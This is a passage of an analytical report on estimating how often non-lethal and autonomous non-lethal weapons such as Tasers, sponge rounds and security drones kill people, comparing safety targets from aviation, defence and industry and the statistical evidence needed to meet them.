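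This design is much better than a collection of hospital cases because it includes people who were barely hurt. But 1,201 people are too few to measure a rare risk. If Tasers killed one in every thousand people they were used on, a study of this size would still have a 30% chance of seeing no such deaths.

The National Institute of Justice panel cited the study when it put the risk of death in an incident involving a Taser at no more than 0.25%, or one in 400. The panel considered that risk acceptable given the alternatives and stressed that the device had not necessarily caused the deaths. That ceiling may be reasonable for comparing Tasers with other kinds of force, but it is far too high to support a claim that a weapon almost never kills.

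The Associated Press, by contrast, counted deaths but not uses of force. Its reporters and their partners identified 1,036 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after American police used force other than firearms, or about two a week (Dunklin, 2024, *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force*). They required official documents for each case and excluded car chases and most deaths in jail.

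The total is the best available evidence that such deaths happen regularly, but it can't give a death rate for any weapon because nobody knows how many similar encounters ended without a death. The most common kinds of force were Tasers and holding people face down, and many cases involved more than one kind. Most drones can't pin a person to the ground, but police officers may hold down someone a drone has disabled. If that person then died, it would be hard to tell whether the drone or the officers caused the death.

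### Missing and disputed deaths

All these counts probably miss deaths. Some injured protesters avoid hospitals because they fear arrest or cannot pay, so medical studies miss them. *Lethal in Disguise 2* found 12 deaths in the medical literature from all countries, but cites a press report that pellet guns had killed 24 people in Kashmir alone since 2010. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that published studies miss a large share of deaths.

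Official statistics have similar gaps. *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) reports that about 270 of the Associated Press's 1,036 cases were missing from three well-known public databases. Federal mortality data flagged police involvement in at most 34% of the deaths. The software that codes American death certificates searches for words such as "police", so it misses police involvement when a doctor leaves them out. The reporters also knew of about 100 other possible cases they had not been able to confirm.

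Even when a death is publicly known, people may disagree about its cause. Medical officials cited police force as a cause or contributing factor in only about half of the Associated Press cases. In many others, they blamed drugs or existing illness and did not mention significant force. In most of the nearly 300 Taser deaths that the National Institute of Justice panel considered, the original investigators had concluded that the device played no part. Some of those conclusions are surely right, since people who fight the police are more likely than average to be intoxicated or seriously ill. But a weapon can kill a person with heart disease who would otherwise have lived for years, and recording the disease as the only cause makes the weapon look safer than it is.

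The dispute over causes changes the Associated Press total by a factor of about two. That matters a great deal to the families and to any court, but it is much smaller than the factor of 90 from choosing a different denominator.

### Estimating harm that nobody can test on people

Researchers can't expose volunteers to a force that might kill them, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence. The US Department of Defense's Instruction 3200.19, *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), grades this evidence on a nine-level scale. Level 1 is a theory of how the weapon affects the body. The next levels cover work on cells, small animals and then large animals, followed by controlled tests on people or surrogates (stand-ins such as dummies). Level 9 combines operational tests on people or surrogates with data from fielding the weapon. The scale describes how much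 is known, and a weapon does not have to reach any particular level.

The Active Denial System, for example, went through nearly the whole sequence. It projects a beam of millimetre waves that heats the skin until people move away. According to LeVine and Rutigliano (2015), in *U.S. Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*, researchers first showed that rats avoided the beam, then tested it on small spots on volunteers' backs in a laboratory, and later tested it on people in the field. In 2001 a prototype repelled more than 95% of stationary volunteers. By the time of their article, field tests had involved more than 12,000 exposures. LeVine worked for the military's non-lethal weapons office and Rutigliano was a Marine Corps lawyer, so both had a professional interest in the programme.

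The reported risk of significant injury is 0.009% to 0.1%, or between one in 11,000 and one in 1,000. Few non-lethal weapons have been tested on so many people, but the volunteers differed from likely targets because they knew what the beam was and could step out of it. The researchers had found that the beam burns skin after a certain time, and the designers added controls to limit the exposure time. Someone who had fallen or was trapped by a crowd would depend entirely on those controls.

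Researchers can test only mild blunt impacts on volunteers. Cadavers show how much force breaks a bone or penetrates the skin, but they have no heartbeat or blood pressure, so they can't show a fatal heart rhythm or most internal bleeding. Test dummies give repeatable measurements, which are useful only if the dummy's chest deforms like a human one. Live animals have working hearts, but their anatomy differs from ours. Computer models can calculate the effects of impacts that nobody has tested, but their builders must check them against the same incomplete data.

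Researchers join these results with a dose-response curve, which gives the probability of an injury at each dose. The dose might be impact energy, exposure time or the amount of gas inhaled. One common version, the log-probit curve, is

P(*d*) = Φ((ln *d* − ln *d*₅₀) / σ)

Here *d*₅₀ is the dose that injures half the subjects, σ measures how much people differ in sensitivity, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Experiments usually measure the middle of the curve, where injuries are common enough to count. A claim that deaths are extremely rare concerns the bottom end, where there are almost no data and the result depends on which formula the researcher chose.

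Suppose a dose of 100 units injures 50% of subjects and a dose of 70 injures 16%. A log-probit curve and a log-logistic curve, which have very similar shapes, can both pass through these two points. At a dose of 20, the log-probit curve predicts 3 injuries per million people and the log-logistic curve about 540. Testing which curve is right would require thousands of animals or cadavers at the low dose, which isn't feasible.

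The US measure, the risk of significant injury, avoids some of this difficulty by asking about a more common outcome than death. Instruction 3200.19 limits it to harm that a weapon may "directly cause", and sorts injuries by the medical care they need:

| Index | Care needed | Counts as significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-aid or help from a comrade | Only if the injury is permanent |
| 1 | Resuscitation, stabilisation or emergency care by a first responder | Yes |
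| 2 | Surgery or other advanced care in a forward hospital | Yes |

The probability of significant injury is a sensible measure for comparing weapons, since such injuries are common enough for researchers to estimate it. To calculate the probability of death from it, they would also need to know what fraction of significant injuries are fatal, which varies with the weapon and with how quickly an ambulance arrives. Seven of the articles that Haar and colleagues reviewed reported that delays in treatment had made injuries worse.

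The word "directly" could also exclude deaths in a crowd crush. The instruction does cover bystanders when a weapon is aimed at equipment, so the developers of a system that shot down drones would have to estimate the risk to people from collateral damage. But it sets no maximum risk. The developers decide what risk is acceptable for each weapon, with advice from the forces that will use it. An independent board of military medical and safety officials reviews the evidence and makes recommendations.

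### Children, older people and the sick

An average risk can be low while some people face a much higher one. Eight of the 17 people on Melaugh's list were children, aged 10 to 15. There are good reasons to expect that a hit is more dangerous for a child, although the list doesn't prove it, because nobody recorded how many of the people hit were children. A child's head is at the height of an adult's chest or stomach, so a shot that misses an adult can hit it, and a smaller body has less tissue to absorb a blow. Older people are more likely to break a hip or bleed inside the skull when they fall, and people with asthma react more strongly to irritants.

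Tests often leave out these people. The National Institute of Justice panel's most reassuring conclusion applied to short shocks in "healthy, normal, nonstressed, nonintoxicated persons". The panel pointed out that the people police shock are often none of these things. Field studies include them, but in small numbers. In the study by Bozeman and colleagues, the median age was 30 and 94% of the subjects were men. The Associated Press found that people in a medical, mental health or drug emergency were especially vulnerable, even to light force.

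A weapon's average risk of killing can look tolerable even when the risk to some people is much higher. Suppose that a weapon kills one in a million healthy adults whom it hits, but one in a thousand people with a certain heart condition, and that 1% of the people hit have the condition. The average risk is about one in 91,000, but about nine in ten of the dead would have the condition. If the weapon were moved to a place where one person in five had the condition, such as a hospital, the average risk would rise to about one in 5,000 without any change to the weapon or its software.

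## How autonomy changes the chance of a death

Replacing the person behind a non-lethal weapon with software can change how often the weapon fires, whom it hits and where, and how soon an injured person gets help. Hardly any field data exist for autonomous non-lethal systems, so estimates of these effects have to rest on a model of a deployment and on the failures of comparable software, mainly in driverless cars and school security cameras.

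### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a security company uses an autonomous drone to guard an industrial site by firing sponge rounds at intruders. The drone has to detect people, classify them, decide whether to use force, aim, fire, stop and call for aid. A mistake at any step can turn a survivable injury into a death, or injure someone who was never a threat.

The software has to detect bystanders and surroundings as well as intruders. If it misses the edge of a loading dock behind an intruder, a round that would have left a bruise can kill him by knocking him off the dock. If it misses a road, he may run into traffic. Some of the best public records of such failures concern the driverless taxi company Waymo, because it has to report safety defects to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction,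 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Classification errors add engagements that should not happen. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. The Baltimore Banner reported that police pointed their guns at him and handcuffed him. The system's maker, Omnilert, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way he held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The district's security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, and the police came anyway. An armed drone controlled by the same software might have fired before anyone looked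 at the picture.

That system analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alarm in ten years, the district would still have about 700 a year, or nearly two a day. The software would also need to recognise frailty. It might identify a child by height, but neither a camera nor a human guard can see asthma or a heart condition. A guard may, however, listen when someone says he is ill.

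An autonomous system can detect a hazard correctly and still make an unsafe decision. On faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A drone could detect that a man is standing on a ladder and still fire if nobody had written a rule against firing in that situation.

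People duck and turn, which makes them harder to aim at than a still target. Bhatt, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Defensive Postures in Computing Probability of Hit*, recorded 26 volunteers in 13 postures and simulated shots at the images. When the simulated weapon aimed at the centre of the torso, crouching modestly raised the probability of a hit to the head, and a wider scatter of shots typically raised it too. In their hypothetical crowds, posture changed the overall risk of significant injury by from a few percentage points to a factor of two. They thought this effect was probably small compared with the uncertainty about how badly a given hit injures someone.

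Distance can matter more. *Guidance for Calculation of Risk of Significant Injury from Blunt Impact Projectiles* (Bhatt, Swallow and colleagues, 2021) models the scatter of shots as a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the range. If the vertical standard deviation is 15 cm at 20 metres, about 2% of shots land at least 30 cm too high. At 40 metres, 16% do. A drone that fires from twice its test distance could therefore send many more rounds towards people's heads, even if its software works as designed.

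After the first round, the software has to decide whether to fire again. An injured man who can't get up may look much like one who refuses to leave. The problem is worse with a Taser, because a person whose muscles have locked can't obey an order. If the software treats that as resistance, it will repeat the shock. Most of the Taser deaths that the National Institute of Justice panel considered involved repeated or prolonged shocks.

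The drone also has to stop, and stay stopped, once the person has fallen, surrendered or begun to leave. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm an autonomous system could do before a person can correct it. He says it depends on the weapon, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the delay before someone intervenes. A drone that fires every two seconds would fire about five more rounds if a supervisor took ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop it.

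Finally, someone has to get help for the injured person. Bhatt and colleagues define the American measure of significant injury by the care an injury needs, not the care the person gets. Bleeding inside the skull therefore counts the same whether a surgeon treats it within an hour or nobody notices it. A guard who fired the shot might see that the man was confused and call an ambulance, while a drone that flew back to its dock could leave him on the ground all night.

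### The chain as a formula

The US military already has a formula for the middle of this chain. In the version that Bhatt and colleagues give in their study of postures, the risk of significant injury is

Σ P(region hit) × P(injury | region hit) × P(injury is significant | injury and region hit)

The sum runs over regions of the body, such as the head and the thorax. The later guidance breaks the calculation into six linked models, from the scatter of shots to the chance that an injury is significant. Its first version used some admittedly rough inputs, such as the assumption that half of all hits to the leg threatened the thigh bone. Bhatt and colleagues called such figures "off-the-cuff approximations".

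This calculation starts once a projectile has hit someone. It leaves out the chance that the software fires at the wrong person, and it doesn't include deaths from a crashing drone. A formula for a whole deployment could be

*P* ≈ *e* × (*h* × *d* + *f*) + *c*

Here *e* is the number of engagements per deployment, which depends on detection, classification and the decision to use force. The number of head strikes per engagement, *h*, depends on aim and on how many rounds the drone fires before it stops. The proportion of head strikes that kill, *d*, depends on the force of the impact, the person's frailty and how soon help arrives. The number of fatal falls per engagement is *f*, and the number of fatal platform crashes per deployment is *c*. A fuller version would add terms for chest injuries, crowd crushes and other causes.

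The following example uses illustrative inputs, not measurements of any real system. It assumes 0.1 engagements per deployment, 0.01 head strikes per engagement, 0.02 deaths per head strike, 0.0001 fatal falls per engagement and 0.000001 fatal crashes per deployment.

| Cause of death | Calculation | Deaths per million deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Head strike | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 20 |
| Fall | 0.1 × 0.0001 | 10 |
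| Platform crash | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 |

The total is 3.1 in 100,000 deployments, so a fleet with 100,000 deployments a year would kill about three people a year. (Strictly, the formula gives the average number of deaths per deployment, but for risks this small it is almost equal to the fatality probability.)

If engineers eliminated head strikes completely, falls and crashes would still kill about one person a year. Halving the proportion of head strikes that kill, perhaps through faster medical care, would save as many lives as halving the number of head strikes. If false alarms doubled the number of engagements, the total would rise to 61 deaths per million deployments, even if the weapon stayed the same. The engagement rate is the hardest input to measure in a laboratory, since it depends on who walks past the drone and what they are carrying.

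Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the deployments are near crowds, with 0.18 engagements per deployment and 0.0005 deaths per engagement. The other half are at quiet sites, where the figures are 0.02 and 0.0001. The simple averages are 0.1 and 0.0003, as in the example, and multiplying them gives 30 deaths per million deployments from engagements. The actual figure would be 46, because the drone fires most often where firing is most dangerous.

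### Where software may do worse than a person

Software is more likely to fail in conditions its developers did not prepare for. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that a targeting system validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, and that such failures can be difficult to detect. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

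Such a weakness can be hard to correct, as Waymo found. By 29 June 2026 the company had updated all its affected cars to improve their recognition of freeway construction zones, but between 1 October and 6 November its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven incidents. They are evidence that the cars can fail to handle a recognisable hazard, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closed lanes that the cars passed safely.

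Some people will try to make the software fail. Scharre describes "spoofing" (sending a system false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting its predictable reactions). In a 2015 study that he cites, image classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that pictures resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. Vision software has improved greatly since then, but deliberate deception still makes estimates based on ordinary tests unreliable. If testers find one dangerous misidentification in a million images, that rate is a poor guide to the risk once someone has found such an image and stuck it on another person's back. Human guards can also fall for a trick, such as a toy gun planted on a classmate, but a trick that fools one guard may not fool the next.

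A flaw in one autonomous system will probably exist in every other system with identical software, as Scharre points out for weapons of the same type. In its filing about the May incidents, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. In the illustrative fleet, a faulty update that made head strikes ten times as common would raise the average from 0.26 deaths a month to about 1.8. A company can also correct a fault across a whole fleet quickly, whereas it would be hard to retrain several thousand guards as fast. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the construction zone, and it later updated every affected car in about two weeks.

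Autonomy could also increase exposure. Scharre argues that commanders can send a recoverable drone out on patrol, whereas launching a single-use weapon is already a decision to use force. Scharre doesn't measure this, but the argument applies well to a security company that no longer has to pay a pilot for each flight. If software halved the fatality probability in the example but the company flew five times as many deployments, deaths would rise from about three a year to about eight. A fair comparison would also have to count any deaths the extra flights prevented, for instance by taking over patrols from guards who carry firearms.

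### Human supervisors

If a company keeps a person to approve each shot, that person might simply accept the software's errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The operator had to approve the engagement and did, and the Patriot killed the Tornado's crew. Scharre quotes an army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

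Nine days later a Patriot shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. The system displayed a false missile track, and the operator switched it from standby to ready. It was in automatic mode, which the operator had either forgotten or never known, so it fired. The two accidents made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the failure was extremely rare per potential observation.

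*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains why adding a human supervisor may not help much. Automation often makes the remaining human work harder, because the supervisor has to understand what the machine is doing and intervene in time. People may also take more risks when they believe a safeguard protects them. Extra safeguards can complicate a system and create new ways for it to fail.

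Scharre and UNIDIR draw on "normal accidents" theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part quickly affects others. But any system with a constant failure probability above zero is almost certain to have an accident eventually, even if it fails only once in a million years. The theory therefore does not show that autonomous non-lethal systems would kill often. It does give a reason to distrust a very low estimate of the chance of a death, because designers may not have imagined the combination of faults that causes the accident. UNIDIR also describes a rival theory, "high reliability" theory, which holds that good organisation and training can make even very hazardous technologies extremely safe.

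### Where software may do better

Human operators make many mistakes that software could avoid. They get tired and frightened, and some fire in anger. A drone has no life of its own to protect, so its designers can make it wait in situations where a guard might fire in self-defence. People also fail at routine screening. In Dallas in 2024, a student got past his school's metal detectors and shot a classmate later that day. Education Week (2026) reports that school police attributed the lapse to "human error".

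Software could also enforce limits that people sometimes ignore, such as the minimum range for sponge rounds. If a drone's rangefinder works, the software could block every shot from too close. It could also cap the length of a shock. These limits depend on sensors and fail-safe design.

More consistent aim could make high shots much rarer. If software halved the scatter in the earlier example, the proportion of shots landing at least 30 cm too high at 20 metres would fall from about 2% to about 0.003%. This estimate assumes that errors follow a normal distribution even far from the aim point, which is doubtful. If the tracking software locked on to the wrong part of the body in one engagement out of a hundred, those errors would far outnumber the high shots caused by scatter.

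Scharre, who stresses the dangers of autonomous weapons, accepts that autonomous systems "may very well perform better than humans" in normal conditions. Rivers reports Waymo's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is even roughly right, Waymo's cars are much safer on average than the drivers they replace, even though the cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. An autonomous weapon could also be safer on average and still make mistakes that almost no person would make.

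Driving is an imperfect comparison, though. Few people on the road try to fool a self-driving taxi, and a car that can't interpret a situation can often stop without hurting anyone. A drone can also hold its fire when a situation is unclear, but buyers who need it to stop attackers will want it to act quickly. Waymo's safety figure comes from a large fleet in daily use, and no autonomous non-lethal system has a comparable public record.

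### Data that would settle the comparison

The most informative study would compare autonomous and human-operated versions of the same weapon at similar sites, randomly assigning one version to each site or shift. Researchers would record every deployment, every shot and where it hit, and how long help took to arrive. They would also follow injured people through hospital to find delayed deaths.

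Such a study would have to be enormous to compare deaths directly. Suppose human operators match the illustrative figures and software halves head strikes, which reduces deaths from 31 to 21 per million deployments. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about four million deployments of each version. To detect the difference in head strikes, from 1% to 0.5% of engagements, they would need only about 47,000 deployments of each version, which would produce about 4,700 engagements.

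Comparing only head strikes could be misleading, because software might aim better and still fire at more of the wrong people. The researchers would also need to compare mistaken engagements, shots outside the permitted range, repeated shots at people who had already fallen, and deaths per site per year. Deaths per site would show whether a safer weapon had failed to reduce deaths because it was cheaper to use and so was used more. The researchers would have to repeat part of the study after major software updates. They should also pay people to try to deceive both versions, since an ordinary trial might contain very few attempts.

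## How small a probability counts as near zero

The illustrative drone fleet would kill about three people a year in 100,000 deployments, which few people would call "almost never". No rule for non-lethal weapons specifies how much lower the figure would have to be. Engineers in aviation, defence and industry work to numerical safety targets, but these cover different events and use different units. Depending on which target someone copied, they could allow the drone fleet one death a year or one in 5,000 years.

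### Targets in aviation and defence

The best-known target comes from airliners. Under the American aviation regulator's current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls, has to be "extremely improbable". That means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

"Catastrophic" here means two or more deaths. A failure that killed a single passenger would normally count as "hazardous", and the limit for those failures is one in ten million per flight hour, a hundred times looser than the catastrophic limit. Most fatal accidents with a non-lethal weapon would kill one person, so the hazardous limit is the closer comparison.

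British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. All system failures together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion hours. An older European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the number 100 is assumed "arbitrarily".

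The FAA does not treat these numbers as goals for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The American military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, calls a mishap "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million. The 2012 edition, amended in September 2023, is still current. According to *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 presentation by McAllister and Turner, a committee chose the probability levels. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions, where it seemed unattainable, as in the phrase "Not one in a million!"

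The military standard lets engineers count mishaps per firing, per flight hour, per year or per lifetime of one item, as long as they document their choice. It rates even an improbable death as a medium risk unless engineers remove the hazard altogether. According to the standard, engineers can't estimate failure probabilities for software from historical data as they do for hardware. It therefore also grades software by how much control it has and how severe the harm could be, and requires more rigorous engineering for the higher grades. A drone whose software picks its own targets could not pass just by meeting the one-in-a-million threshold.

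### Targets in industry and for individual people

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as stopping a press when a sensor detects someone's hand inside. At the highest of its four safety integrity levels, a function needed no more than once a year may fail between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000, according to a table by the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. For functions used more often, the highest level allows between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours.

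The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) says the levels exist because "systematic" failures, such as software errors and mistakes in the specification, are important as well as random hardware faults. In mid-November 2026 the 2010 edition of the standard was still the published one, but voting had just closed on its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, and the commission's list of significant changes does not include new failure rates.

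Not every failure of a safety function kills someone. Suppose a drone has a lockout that blocks shots from too close, and the lockout fails one time in 10,000. If one in 1,000 of those failures kills someone, there is one death for every ten million times the lockout has to act.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers the risk to each person instead of the risk from each machine. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set the limit of tolerable risk at one death in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It regarded risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The workers' limit was close to the risk in the most dangerous occupations of the time. One in a million is far below a person's overall chance of dying, which averages roughly one in 100 a year over a lifetime.

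### Converting the targets to deaths per deployment

Applying any of these targets to the drone fleet requires knowing how long the drones fly and whom they put at risk. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 drones, each guarding one site. Each drone makes 100 deployments a year, flies for half an hour each time and lasts five years. At each site, the same ten people are within reach during every deployment, and they share the risk equally.

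Estimating deaths under the aviation target also requires assuming how many failure conditions there are. If there are ten, each of which would kill one person and is exactly at the limit of one in ten million per flight hour, their combined probability is one in a million per flight hour, or one in two million per half-hour deployment. That gives 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years.

The HSE's limits apply to a person's annual risk. Each person at a site is present for 100 deployments a year and bears a tenth of the risk each time, so their annual risk is ten times the fatality probability per deployment. A limit of one in 10,000 a year therefore allows a probability of one in 100,000 per deployment, or one death a year across the fleet.

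The table adds the military figure, treating all the ways the drone could kill as a single hazard:

| Target | Fatality probability per deployment | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for the public | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Military "improbable", counted per deployment | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| Aviation limit for failures that kill one person | 1 in 2 million | 0.05 |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |
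| Aviation's one in a billion, applied to single deaths | 1 in 200 million | 0.0005 |
| Military "improbable", counted per drone lifetime | 1 in 500 million | 0.0002 |

The two military rows are based on the same number from the same standard, but they differ by a factor of 500 because a drone is deployed 500 times in its lifetime.

The HSE rows depend heavily on who is nearby, because a limit on each person's risk does not cap the total number of deaths. If the ten people were different every time, a million people a year would each be exposed once, and the limit of one in 10,000 would allow 100 deaths a year.

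The problem with the aviation rows is that they count only failures. An airliner that works as designed doesn't hurt anyone, but a sponge round that hits where the software aimed it can still cause a fatal fall. In the illustrative chain, such falls caused about one death a year. A manufacturer could meet the aviation target without preventing any of these deaths.

### One person, one operator and a whole country

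A one-in-a-million chance of a death per deployment is nearly negligible for the owner of a single site. With 100 deployments a year, the chance of a death there is one in 10,000 a year. But a company whose fleet makes 100,000 deployments a year should expect 0.1 deaths a year, or about one a decade, and a country with 200 such fleets should expect 20 deaths a year.

The person the drone fires at faces a higher risk than the headline figure suggests, because only one deployment in ten leads to an engagement. If nearly all of the risk falls on the target, that person's chance of dying is about one in 100,000.

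The FAA describes an extremely improbable failure as one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of a type. This definition handles scale better than aviation's numerical limits because the required probability shrinks as use grows, so it is probably the best reading of "almost never" for a weapon too. The drone fleet makes 500,000 deployments in its five-year life. If "not anticipated" means a chance of at most 5%, the fatality probability must be at most about one in ten million per deployment. At one in a million, the chance of at least one death over the fleet's life would be 39%. The illustrative drone's fatality probability is 31 in a million, about 300 times the limit.

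If the same model flew in all 200 fleets, the requirement would tighten to about one in two billion. It may be impossible to demonstrate a probability that low. The requirement would also be stricter than aviation's standard for single deaths, since the FAA accepts that a hazardous failure may occur a few times in the life of an aircraft type.

### Rival ways to choose the number

The simplest approach is a fixed ceiling on the probability that a system kills someone. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes ceilings of this kind for advanced AI, with a regulator choosing the maximum for each kind of risk. Everyone knows the limit in advance, and a company can't argue that its product is useful enough to deserve an exception. The main objection is that a ceiling ignores benefits, so it could ban a drone that killed one person a year even if it saved ten.

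A ceiling also needs a unit. Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative thresholds, such as one in 100,000, but don't say whether they apply per year, per system or for all time. They also point out that the 0.1% in an American nuclear safety goal is a share of certain other risks that Americans face, not a probability of death. If those risks killed one person in 2,000 each year, the goal would be one in two million a year.

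English law instead requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Ladkin (2008), the HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets this test. An operator has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better rangefinder would prevent one death every ten years in the drone fleet, or half a death over the drones' five-year life. At £200 per drone, the rangefinder would cost £400,000 per death prevented, and the operator would almost certainly have to fit it. At £20,000 per drone, it would cost £40 million per death prevented, and the operator probably would not have to.

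The advantage of this test is that a company must keep looking for improvements, whereas under a fixed ceiling it can stop once it complies. But the test sets no maximum risk, so a weapon that nobody knows how to make safe could pass while killing people regularly. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes something similar in American weapons programmes, which set the threshold for an attribute at what the available technology can achieve at low to medium risk. The HSE avoids the problem by combining the test with its upper limits.

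Another option is to require that the software kill no more often than a trained person with the same weapon. The argument for this is strong when the software replaces a guard who would otherwise fire the same sponge rounds, because rejecting software that kills less often would then mean more deaths. But the human record may be bad. Software that matched the police and soldiers in Northern Ireland, with about one death for every 5,000 plastic rounds, would meet this standard. Meeting it can be a good reason to prefer the software to a person, but it doesn't show that the software almost never kills.

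The most permissive standard compares the weapon with the force it replaces, as the Pentagon's 1996 policy did. A drone with a fairly high fatality probability could still save many lives if it replaced shootings often enough. The illustrative fleet kills about three people in 10,000 engagements a year. If ten of those engagements, or one in 1,000, each replaced a shooting that had a 30% chance of killing the person, the drones would save about as many people as they killed. If fewer did, the drones would kill more people than they saved.

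Even at the break-even point, different people would die than before. Nearly all of the three deaths would be of people whom a guard would have warned, followed or left alone.

### Risk without consent

Airline passengers choose to fly, and workers generally accept some risk in return for pay and can learn about at least some of the dangers. The HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Someone a security drone fires at has not agreed to the risk, and if the drone has mistaken him for an intruder, he gets no benefit either.

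Some risk can be acceptable even when the people exposed to it haven't consented. People under flight paths and pedestrians near roads haven't consented to the risk of a crash. But they share in the benefits of transport, and nobody deliberately aims a vehicle at them. Attackers have a weaker complaint than bystanders, because they could have avoided the risk by not attacking. That would justify a higher risk limit for attackers, but only if the software could reliably identify them.

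The objection is strongest against the two comparative standards, because they let a benefit to one person offset a death imposed on another. A regulator who took it seriously would limit the risk to each person, including frail people and people the software engages by mistake. Because that limit does not cap total deaths, the regulator would also need a ceiling on expected deaths across all fleets, and could require operators to reduce the risk further wherever reasonably practicable. The regulator could then add a comparison with human guards, so that a machine within both limits would still fail if it killed more often than the guards it replaced.

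## What trials and field use without a death can prove

A limit on the fatality probability is useful only if somebody can show that a system meets it. The most direct evidence is many deployments without a death, in trials or in ordinary use. But for a limit of one in a million or less, few weapon makers could complete enough deployments before selling a product.

### The bound from a clean record

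Suppose that each deployment of a drone has the same probability *p* of killing somebody, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* deployments without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper confidence bound, set that chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true probability were above the bound, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no deaths.

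After 10,000 deployments without a death, the bound is therefore 3 in 10,000, which is a weak result for a fairly large trial. The illustrative security drone, which kills somebody in about 31 of every million deployments, would have a 73% chance of completing that many without a death.

The fleet in the earlier examples makes 100,000 deployments a year, so the limits discussed above would require the following records:

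| Fatality probability per deployment to rule out | Deployments needed without a death | Years of the fleet's use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 |
| 1 in 200 million | 600 million | 6,000 |

The drones last five years, so even one in a million would take six generations of hardware.

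The required number also depends on the confidence level. The bound is about 4.6/*n* at 99% confidence and 0.7/*n* at 50%. According to *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, about 700,000 deployments without a death would be enough to claim a risk of at most one in a million. At 99%, the same claim would take about 4.6 million, so readers can't tell how large a maker's record is if the maker leaves out the confidence level.

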